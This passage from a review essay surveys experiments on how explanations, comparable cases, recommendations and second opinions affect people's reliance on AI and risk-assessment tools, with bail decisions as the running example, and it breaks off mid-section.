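Chen and colleagues rightly call their numerical analysis exploratory. They compared each display with unaided answers but did not compare the two displays directly. The improvement with comparable cases was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but fell just short of significance for incomes (p = 0.07). Most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, and 42% considered themselves experts, so they may have been unusually alert to a model's errors.

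The experiment also had no group that saw only the model's prediction, so it can suggest that comparable cases are better than feature attributions, but it can't show that they are better than a prediction alone.

The claim that people and the model together beat either one alone depends heavily on the model's extra errors. With comparable cases, participants predicting incomes were right in 91% of the cases where the model was right and 38% of those where it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with the model at its normal accuracy, they would be right 80.7% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the model alone. For professions, they would be right 75.8% of the time and the model alone 75.4%. In ordinary use, people would therefore have almost no advantage over simply copying the model. They might also behave differently, perhaps less watchfully, with a model that was wrong less often.

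### When people see only the neighbours

Casolin and colleagues ran the larger of the two experiments, and it did include a plain prediction. Its 274 participants were university students, other people recruited on campus and Mechanical Turk workers. Each saw 12 photographs of birds and named the species with the help of reference pictures. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. The system was right about seven of the 12 birds, and participants knew only that it was about as accurate as an average person.

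One group saw the suggestion alone. Another also saw the parts of the image that mattered most, estimated with SHAP. A third saw the two most similar images from the system's training data, and a fourth saw those images with the important parts marked. The table uses the two reliance rates from the first section, averaged over participants:

| Display | Switched to right advice | Held out against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
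|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41% | 89% | 67% |
| Feature attribution | 33% | 84% | 66% |
| Comparable images | 49% | 79% | 65% |
| Comparable images with feature attribution | 50% | 73% | 63% |

People who saw comparable images accepted more correct advice, but also more incorrect advice. These effects roughly cancelled out, so their final accuracy was no better than that of people who saw only the suggestion. This is consistent with the images increasing agreement without helping people tell good advice from bad.

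Casolin and colleagues' significant results apply to comparable images in general, because the comparisons combined the two groups that saw comparable images, with or without feature attributions. Together, these groups switched to right advice more often than people who saw only feature attributions (by 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points, 99% confidence interval). They also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation (by 1.0 to 24.6 points, 95% confidence interval). The group that saw both kinds of explanation resisted wrong advice least often, so it contributed a good deal to the second result. Several of Chen and colleagues' participants had asked for a display that marked the important features in the examples, but Casolin and colleagues' version of it did no better than the images alone.

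In a second task, participants saw the explanations for four new birds and guessed what the system would suggest. When the system was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it suggested, people with comparable images guessed its suggestion correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with feature attributions. Predicting a system's answer is a reasonable test of understanding, but these participants had not become any better at recognising when to reject the answer.

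### What could reconcile the two experiments

The same two rates can be calculated from Chen and colleagues' counts. Participants switched to a right prediction in 71% of possible instances with feature attributions and 62% with comparable cases. They resisted a wrong prediction in 42% of possible instances with feature attributions and 63% with comparable cases. Comparable cases therefore made people less willing to follow the model in this experiment, but more willing in the other.

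The most likely reason is that Casolin and colleagues left out the labels. Their participants saw two similar birds without the real species or the system's answer for either. The researchers omitted the labels because they would have given the group with examples more information than the group with feature attributions. That is a fair way to compare two styles of explanation, but it removed what had helped Chen and colleagues' participants most.

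The neighbours in the bird experiment also nearly always matched the system's suggestion. For four of the five birds that the system got wrong, both neighbours belonged to the species it had suggested. A participant who was unsure therefore saw two more birds that looked like the one in question and had the markings of the suggested species. The images were genuine, but they led people toward the wrong answer. Casolin and colleagues cite an earlier bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which the same kind of example misled experts in particular.

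Printing the true species would not have helped much with those four birds, since the neighbours did belong to the suggested species. Labels reveal a problem only when the system has also made mistakes on the neighbours. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model was wrong about both neighbours in about three in ten of the decisions it got wrong. When the model was wrong but had been right about both neighbours, participants gave the right answer only 27% of the time, so they may have been misled in much the same way.

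Thinking aloud may also matter, because it probably made Chen and colleagues' participants look at the neighbours more carefully. Casolin and colleagues question whether people would get the same benefit without it. A busy judge might resemble either Casolin and colleagues' Mechanical Turk participants, who were paid $1.20 plus five cents for each correct final answer, or Chen and colleagues' participants, who were paid $35 for a 45-minute session with a researcher watching.

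The labels could plausibly explain why the two experiments' results conflict, but the experiments also differed in task, participants and procedure. An experiment that showed everyone the same neighbours and varied only the labels could test this explanation, but no one has run it yet.

### Mushrooms, shares and medicine

Experiments on other subjects also have mixed results. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared nearest-neighbour images with heat maps of the important pixels and with descriptions of the visual concepts the network detected. Participants used an image classifier to make decisions about wild mushrooms, where a mistake could be fatal. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall, but the effect varied by mushroom. The explanations worked particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt a specific classification, which fits the account above.

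By contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a 2023 stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people followed highly confident but wrong predictions more often with example-based explanations than with feature-based or rule-based ones. High confidence and examples that support the prediction are likely to occur together, because a model tends to be confident when similar training cases all had the same outcome.

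How people use the examples may also affect reliance. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants saw a typical example of each category instead of the nearest neighbours, and had to rate how similar the examples were to the image they were judging. These participants relied less on wrong predictions than people given feature-based explanations. The rating may have helped because it made people check the resemblance instead of assuming it. A court could ask a judge to name the most important difference between the defendant and each neighbour before reading the outcomes.

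There is less evidence from medicine. Casolin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Du and colleagues that compared feature contributions with examples in a clinical decision tool and found no significant difference in how often people accepted its recommendations. The finding doesn't show whether either explanation helped people reject bad recommendations. The bird and mushroom experiments can't show what would happen in a hospital either. A radiologist who sees a similar scan has the training to notice a difference that a layperson would miss, although Morrison and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on expertise alone.

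Newer work uses simulated participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs an AI model to act as a participant in a reliance study and gives it a census record, a prediction and two nearest neighbours. Each neighbour is shown with its real label and the prediction made for it, as in Chen and colleagues' display. Simulations like this could cheaply rule out bad designs, but they can't show how a person under time pressure would react to the same display.

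### Comparable cases in court

No published experiment seems to have shown judges comparable cases alongside a risk score, with or without those cases' outcomes. The closest evidence is Wang and Yin's re-arrest task, which tested laypeople and drew its comparable cases from those the model had predicted correctly.

The display may help less in court than it did in Chen and colleagues' study, even if it shows outcomes and predictions. Their warning signal worked because the model made systematic mistakes about some kinds of people. But many wrong predictions of re-arrest, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, happen because the person had the less likely outcome. Suppose Cole's 45% chance of a new arrest is exactly right, and the screen turns it into a prediction of no new arrest. Two comparison cases with the same 45% risk would both have a new arrest about 20% of the time. The judge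 would then see two wrong predictions about people like Cole and might order stricter supervision, even though his score was correct.

A county could reduce this problem by replacing the handful of neighbours with a count. It could report how many defendants with exactly Cole's nine answers were released and how many of those had a new arrest. If several hundred had been released, a large gap between their rearrest rate and the printed 45% would be good evidence that the score doesn't fit the county. The counts would be less vivid than individual cases, and they wouldn't lead the judge to look for differences between Cole and one particular person.

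Judges might also take past cases more seriously than laypeople do, because comparing a case with earlier ones is a normal part of legal reasoning. That habit could help them spot a false resemblance. But lawyers choose precedents for the reasoning behind them, and argue in open court about whether they apply. Software would choose Cole's three neighbours by a distance formula. Unless the court disclosed both the formula and the neighbours, his lawyer could not argue that three other cases were closer.

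## What changes when the tool offers a recommendation, or several?

Explanations and comparable cases add information about a score, but many tools also recommend an action. Martin Cole's scores lead to Level 3 in Tuolumne County only because local officials drew the matrix that way. Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation still changes decisions, even though it follows mechanically from scores the judge may already know. Researchers have also tested screens that show a second answer, a second opinion or a list of options. These mostly make people rely less on the tool's first choice without making them more accurate.

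### Kentucky attaches a recommendation to an existing score

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studies a 2011 change in Kentucky's bail system. Court staff scored defendants on twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. A pretrial officer then described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the points. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail.

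*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article about the study, includes a points table that would give Cole 7 points for the pending charge, 2 for the missed court date and 2 for the misdemeanour conviction. If nothing else on the list applied to him, his total of 11 would make him a moderate risk. Before 8 June 2011, a judge who heard "moderate" got no advice on how to respond. From that date, a new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

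The legislature was asking for much more leniency than judges had shown. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, not below 14. Both cut-offs are compatible with the same risk scores, so the choice was a policy decision.

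### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out offences for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the switch to citations would have changed the mix of defendants.

One comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, since they got no recommendation before or after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law, and the few months of data before the law show no sign of diverging trends.

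Her other comparison looks only at defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points has nearly the same predicted risk as someone with 14, but after the law only the person with 13 got the recommendation. They also differed in other ways, so Albright compared the gap between them before and after the law:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between 14 points and 13 | The label, and fewer earlier felony convictions | The same, plus the recommendation |
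| Increase in release without money bail | 6.5 percentage points | 12.7 percentage points |

Her first estimate of the recommendation's effect is the difference between the two gaps, 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted release without money bail to about 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of nearly 40%.

This estimate may still include some effect of the score, because the law also made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level. Some judges may have started hearing it only then. To find out how many, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After the law, the better label raised release without money bail by 9.9 points. Before the law it did so by 7.9 points, or 80% as much, which suggests that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. The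 correction is then:

recommendation effect = 6.2 − (1 − 0.80) × label effect

The label effect here is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The gap that existed before the law limits it to 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1 points. The recommendation effect therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which Albright reports as a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for marginal cases. McKay gives 50% for defendants just below the cut-off, describing a September 2024 version of the paper. In the April 2025 version, 50% is the uncorrected estimate for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

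The 30–40% range is less precise than it looks, because it comes from point estimates and the period before the law lasted less than three months. If judges had been using the risk level in 50% of cases instead of 80%, the label effect could be as large as 13 percentage points, and the lower end of the range would fall to about zero. The percentages also depend on the starting rate. Before the law, judges released 18% of defendants who scored 13 points without money bail, and relative to that rate the increase would be about 26–34%.

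A separate test makes the result more credible. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge hardly needs a label to see that someone with no record and a minor charge is low risk, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for these defendants, from 66%. This is hard to explain if a recommendation matters only because it reveals the score.

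The recommendation could still give judges new information. "Moderate" doesn't correspond to any stated probability, so a judge who learns that the legislature wants moderate-risk defendants released might infer that they are safer than the word suggests. But this could hardly explain the change for people with no points.

### Does a recommendation make mistakes cheaper?

Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge sets bail that keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can see what that person would have done outside. In her model, a judge requires money bail when:

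chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct

The judge weighs the harm they expect to suffer from each decision, mainly to their reputation. Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which would harm the judge by 4 units, and release has a 30% chance of leading to misconduct, which would harm the judge by 10. The expected harm is 2 from requiring money and 3 from release, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation lets the judge say that the legislature wanted this release, the harm from misconduct might fall to 6. The expected harm from release would then be 1.8, and the judge would release the defendant while still estimating a 30% chance of misconduct.

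If the recommendation works by easing judges' fear of blame, lenient decisions should increase where it applies and stay level elsewhere, as they did in Kentucky. But other motives would produce the same pattern. Following the recommendation took slightly less effort than giving a reason for overriding it. Some judges may also have believed that the legislature was entitled to set the policy. People with no record and a minor charge rarely embarrass the judge who releases them, so in their cases, effort or deference seems at least as plausible an explanation as fear of blame.

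The direct evidence on blame is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a low bail that didn't fit the risk assessment. A better test would compare judges who had more to lose from a bad release with judges who had less, such as those close to an election and those far from one. The Kentucky evidence is therefore stronger on whether recommendations have an effect of their own than on why they do.

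Two other studies that Albright discusses also suggest that recommendations affect decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that when arithmetic mistakes made sentencing guideline recommendations too high or too low, the mistakes affected the sentences judges gave. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, though the agency changed the risk predictions at the same time.

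Judges in Kentucky kept a good deal of independence. A 15-point rise from the starting rate of 31% implies that they still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

### What a second option could do

Cole's screen could show Level 2 beside Level 3. A change in the judge's decision could then come about in three ways, and each would leave a different trace in an experiment:

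| Effect | What it would mean for Cole's judge | How it would appear in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| More information | Level 2 comes with a relevant reason that the judge had missed | More changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong |
| Less anchoring | The judge no longer starts from Level 3 | Fewer answers match the tool's first choice, whether or not it is right |
| More freedom | The judge already favoured Level 2 and now has the tool's support for it | More people keep the answer they would have given without the tool |

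Offering several recommendations can give people more information, anchor them less to the tool's first choice, and leave them freer to follow their own preference. Only more information reliably improves decisions. Less anchoring helps when the tool's first choice is wrong but hurts when it is right, and more freedom helps only if the person's own preference is better than the tool's. Less anchoring and more freedom both reduce agreement with the first choice, so to distinguish them, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the tool. Most experiments with several options did not ask participants for that answer.

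### Reasons for the model's second-best answer

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of showing people reasons for a second answer. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Each condition had around 100 participants.

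Everyone who had help saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw the words that supported that answer, and others saw the words that supported each of the model's top two answers. An adaptive display showed the supporting words for only the first answer when the model's confidence was above its median, and for both answers when confidence was lower.

In the review tasks, the second set of reasons appeared for the 25 answers with low confidence. These included seven of the model's eight errors across the 50 reviews, but the other 18 were right. Participants who rejected the model whenever they saw the second set would have corrected seven errors and made 18 new ones. To benefit, they had to use the reasons to work out which of the 25 answers were wrong.

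People who saw only the model's answer and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people without help. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy beyond this in any of the tasks. Accuracy on the reviews was no better when an expert wrote the explanations instead of the software, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

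On low-confidence cases, participants who saw the adaptive display agreed with the model less often than those who saw reasons for its first answer alone. Bansal and colleagues regard this as promising, and it fits the idea that the display reduced anchoring. It is weak evidence that the display gave participants more information, because their answers were not significantly better. Every group also saw the model's confidence, which already marked the same cases as doubtful, so the adaptive display had less to add. Since participants gave no answer before seeing the model's, some may have just felt freer to follow their own first impression.

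### A second opinion that disagrees

A screen can show another person's answer instead of the model's second choice. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave its answer for every review and was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another worker's answer.

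The second opinions came from workers who had agreed with the model often (77% of the time), about half the time, or seldom (30%). All three kinds made participants follow the model less, whether it was right or wrong. Second opinions from the high-agreement workers reduced over-reliance by 12 percentage points but increased wrongful rejection of right answers by 6. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes together imply that accuracy fell by about 1.6 points, though Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. At those rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the model was right less than about 66% of the time.

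The quality of the second opinions makes the result more revealing. Lu and colleagues report how often each group of workers agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong, and in a yes-or-no task this is enough to work out how accurate the workers were:

| Second opinion from workers who agreed with the model | Accuracy of the second opinion |
|---|---|
| Often | 72% |
| About half the time | 52% |
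| Seldom | 42% |

Over-reliance fell most when participants saw the opinions of workers who did worse than a coin toss, so disagreement itself, rather than good advice, seems to have made them doubt the model. The researchers' statistical analysis supports this. It estimates that disagreement reduced reliance by similar amounts whether the model was right or wrong. When the model was right, a typical participant followed it about 87% of the time without a second opinion and 67% of the time when a high-agreement worker disagreed with it. When the model was wrong, the figures were 79% and 55%.

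Participants probably had little else to go on, because few of them can have read the reviews properly. Each review was at least 280 words long, but the median participant finished all 20, along with the instructions and a survey, in 176 seconds. Even if they spent all that time on the reviews, they would have had to read about 1,900 words a minute. A judge who has studied the case might use a second opinion to recheck a disputed fact, but we can't tell from this experiment how well that would work.

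In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model, although they were still the workers' answers. Changing the stated source made no significant difference to reliance. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group without them. A court that added a second algorithm as a safeguard could therefore make worse decisions if the second algorithm often disagreed with the first when the first was right.

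In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, people saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Only 34% of participants in one group and 39% in the other did so. Among the 31 people who consulted a high-agreement worker at least once, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button, and they did not reject significantly more right answers. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of people who chose to ask. They asked for help 47% of the time when the model was right and 51% when it was wrong, so they were not very good at judging when they needed it. Across everyone who had the button, over-reliance did not fall significantly, and people still rejected more right answers.

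### Five antidepressants on one screen

Professionals may use a list of options differently, since they can judge the alternatives for themselves. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, read short descriptions of invented patients with depression and each chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios. In twelve of these, the screen listed five options, with predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on each one or drop out, and highlighted one drug as the recommendation. The researchers invented the recommendations, making eight good and four bad, but told the clinicians that each came from a different machine-learning model.

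Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, with 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst:

| What the clinicians saw | Average score of the drug they chose |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Good recommendation | 0.384 |
| Bad recommendation | 0.299 |
| All recommendations together | 0.356 |

Compared with no recommendation, good recommendations did not significantly improve clinicians' choices, and bad ones made them significantly worse. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the highlighted drug. Their overall score instead stayed about the same as without recommendations, because the harm from one bad recommendation cancelled the small benefit of two good ones.

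When the recommendation was bad, Jacobs and colleagues changed only the highlighted drug, and the other four on the list were still ones the experts considered reasonable. Seeing better alternatives did not protect clinicians from the error, which may be partly because the highlighting presented one drug as the recommendation and the other four as second choices. But no group saw the recommendation alone, so the list may have helped in a way the experiment couldn't detect.

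Explanations did not help either. Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation, but significantly lower, 0.262, when they saw a bad recommendation along with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to it. Bad recommendations with other explanations did not lower scores significantly, but the differences between the explanations were not significant.

Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar. The more familiar clinicians were more confident and found the recommendations more useful, but their choices matched the experts' less well. They seem to have followed their own preferences, which in this case were worse than the advice. Because clinicians rated their own familiarity, the ratings may partly measure self-confidence.

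### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes dropping the single recommendation. He compares today's tools to a friend who always announces an answer and then defends it. He prefers a friend who asks what you are considering and points out what counts for and against it, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then check the other diagnoses in the same way.

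Miller argues that his approach should lead to better decisions because a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer and takes away their control over which possibilities to examine. He cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on an early diagnosis did badly and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The trainees who did best settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach probably demands more mental effort.

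Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is:

weight of evidence = log [P(x, if h is true) / P(x, if h is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 40% of defendants with a new arrest had a pending charge, compared with 20% of those without a new arrest. A pending charge then has a weight of log(0.40/0.20), or about 0.69, in favour of a new arrest.

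Participants recruited online saw six facts about a house and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. They used one of three displays:

| Display | Model's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Shown | For and against the model's answer |
| Explanation only | Hidden | For and against the model's answer |
| Hypothesis-driven | Hidden | For and against all three prices |

This design partly separates the effects of a second option. The first two displays differ only in whether people see the recommendation, and the last two only in how much evidence they see. Le and colleagues report that people with evidence on all three prices made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups. They over-relied on the model less than people who saw its recommendation, but rejected slightly more of its right answers. Compared with people who saw only the explanation, they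 rejected significantly fewer right answers. Neither group saw a recommendation, so the extra evidence itself seems to have helped.

The recommendation may not have been well hidden, though. Le and colleagues made the three prices equally common in the data, and they note that the model can then choose the price with the largest total weight of evidence. Participants could therefore add up the evidence to work out what the model would have recommended. They may have done better partly because this display let them compare the totals, while the explanation-only display covered just one price.

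*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reached the opposite result later the same year. In its experiment, one group could request evidence for and against each option, another had no AI help, and a third had both recommendations and evidence. Decisions did not improve significantly, and participants made little use of the evidence. One likely reason for the conflict is that Le and colleagues put all the evidence on the screen, while here people had to ask for it. Most participants in the third experiment by Lu and colleagues never asked for a second opinion either, and the control that Miller wants to give people is of little use if they don't exercise it.

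No controlled comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to have resolved the conflict between the two 2024 experiments. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) applies the framework in a long-running clinical case study, which can show how the framework might fit into medical work but not whether it leads to better decisions than a recommendation would.

### What two-sided evidence could add in court

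The approach is less useful when a tool predicts only whether someone will be arrested, because evidence for one outcome is then evidence against the other. In the example above, the pending charge has a weight of 0.69 for a new arrest and −0.69 for no new arrest, so a second column on the judge's screen would repeat the first with the signs reversed. A feature attribution that lists the facts on both sides already contains this information, although two columns might make judges pay more attention to the facts in a defendant's favour.

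Choosing a release level means choosing among several actions, not among hypotheses about the defendant. Cole's record is evidence about his risk, not about whether monthly check-ins are worthwhile. Miller recognises that his framework does not help people decide how much different outcomes matter. He also recommends it for infrequent decisions in which people have time to explore, whereas a bail call lasts a few minutes.

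A second recommendation could still affect a judge by changing who gets the blame. If Albright is right, a screen that shows only Level 3 gives Cole's judge some protection from blame for choosing Level 3 and may leave the judge more exposed to it for choosing Level 2. A screen that offers both would protect either choice, so the judge's own preference would count for more. Lenient judges might become more lenient and strict judges stricter, even with the same estimate of Cole's risk.

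Nobody seems to have tested this with judges. An experiment could ask judges for a decision first, then show some of them one recommended level and others two. If those who picked the second level had mostly chosen it already, showing it would have given them more freedom to act on their own view. If judges who had first chosen something else also switched to it, researchers would need cases with a known error in the recommendation to tell whether those judges had learned something or had only become less attached to the tool's first choice.

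## Why do explanations so often fail to separate good advice from bad?

Explanations and extra options often change how much people follow a tool, but seldom help them tell when it is right. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. People may not read the explanation, or may read it and still have no way to check the answer. Checking may take more effort than it is worth. An explanation may make any answer more convincing, including a wrong one. These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, a clearer display might help people who skim, but not people who can't check the answer.

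### A test with COMPAS data

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 Mechanical Turk workers to make 50 yes-or-no predictions each. Half predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether people in census records had high incomes. In each half, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was right.

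The explanations were short rules from a program called anchor LIME. Each rule lists a few facts about a person that settle the model's prediction, regardless of the person's other facts. An invented example is "more than five prior offences, therefore a new offence".

On the COMPAS task, unaided people were right 63.7% of the time, and neither the prediction nor the explanation changed this significantly. On the census task, the prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but explanations did not significantly improve that ability.

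The COMPAS result is weaker evidence than it seems. The model was right about 69% of the time, so even people who copied it every time would have improved their accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. With 50 people per group and the observed variation in accuracy between people, a difference had to be about 5 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of an explanation that produced half the possible improvement.

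Many researchers had expected explanations to help because people do well on easier tests of them. In one common test, people predict the model's answer. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real decision. Alufaisan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that neither people's performance on proxy tasks nor their trust and preferences reliably predicted how well they made actual decisions. For example, someone who has learned the PSA's points table can correctly predict Martin Cole's score of 5 without knowing any more about whether police will arrest him again.

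### People often skim

The most direct evidence on attention comes from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025). Participants recruited online predicted whether each of 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The system was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a feature attribution, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

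In the second of two rounds, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. Across both rounds, participants gave 44.8% of their final answers within five seconds, but a quarter of the 283 people analyzed had no explanation to read. Alufaisan and colleagues also found that adding an explanation did not make people take meaningfully longer to answer, which suggests that their participants skimmed too.

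The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the system's suggestion matched every participant's first answer, so it tested attention when people had the least reason to be attentive. In general, people spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that didn't. Final answers given in under two seconds were also more accurate than those that took more than 20 seconds (75.1% versus 66.8%), perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases.

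Longer reading didn't reliably improve people's judgment either. People given text explanations took about four times as long over their final answers as people given no explanation. When their first answer conflicted with a correct suggestion, people in the text group with no AI experience switched to the suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 73% when the suggestion was wrong. They spent time on the explanations and were convinced by them almost as often when the suggestion was wrong, so inattention can't be the whole problem.

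### Reasons that nobody can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. In its clearest example, an AI system gives the answer that a maze has a way out and draws the path as an explanation. Finding a path can take a long search, but tracing the drawn one takes seconds and reveals whether it crosses a wall. A person can therefore benefit even from a system that is wrong more often than they are. However, a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

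A feature attribution for re-arrest doesn't let the reader check whether the prediction is right. Cole's pending charge adds three points toward new arrest whether or not police arrest him again. People who judge the model's reasons instead of its answer can accept a wrong answer because the reason is plausible, or reject a right answer because the reason is bad. Even someone who correctly spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem alone. Fok and Weld add that verification is less useful when chance affects the outcome, as it does with re-arrest.

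They support the theory with 29 results from published experiments, and look for cases in which people with an AI system outperformed both unaided people and the system alone:

| Did the explanation allow people to check the answer? | Results | Did people with the system outperform both? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

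Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results were known. Knowing that an explanation had failed could have made them more likely to call it uncheckable, which would make the pattern look stronger than it is. The five successes also came from a maze task and four question-answering tasks, which differ from predicting re-arrest in many ways besides whether the explanations can be checked.

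A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how easy the answer is to check. Fok and Weld suggest a maze with three exits, where people must find the nearest one. They predict that drawing only the path to the recommended exit won't help, because people can't compare it with the others, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will.

Judges can still check the recorded facts behind a score. A feature attribution could help them choose which facts to ask about, as one judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study suggested counterfactuals could. But experiments that give participants only accurate profiles can't detect this benefit.

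### Letting people question the model

A fixed explanation might also fail because people can't ask follow-up questions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this with 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers on each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or violate the terms of pretrial release, and in the third they guessed people's professions from short biographies. Some participants could create their own counterfactuals by changing a defendant's age, race or record and seeing how the prediction changed. Others saw only a fixed feature attribution.

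People with the interactive display were more likely than those with the fixed display to call the help useful on both defendant tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate or less prone to over-reliance on any task. People in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes to finish the experiment, compared with seven for the others. In a pilot study with 15 people, one participant said of the controls, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." That complaint is reasonable if the controls show how the model behaves but not whether its answer is right.

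Liu and colleagues also tested whether people catch more errors when a model meets unfamiliar cases. They trained the models only on defendants above a certain age (25 and over in the pretrial data, 26 and over in COMPAS) and then included younger ones in the experiment. This table shows how often the models and people with no help were right:

| | Older defendants | Younger defendants |
|---|---|---|
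| Pretrial model | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Unaided people, pretrial task | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| COMPAS model | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Unaided people, COMPAS task | 60.0% | 54.5% |

The models lost most of their advantage on younger defendants, but people who had their help still did not significantly outperform them. On the pretrial task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But the same difference appeared among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so people may judge young defendants differently from the model without recognising that its advice is bad.

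The researchers suggest, among other things, telling people how similar a case is to those in the training data. That would give people some information about when the model is likely to fail, which a list of reasons does not.

### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five maze experiments with 731 participants in total, over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much participants were paid. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions, so it isn't inevitable, although some researchers attribute it to biases that people can't avoid.

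A simple formula illustrates the idea, leaving aside the right answers that a careless check might lead someone to reject:

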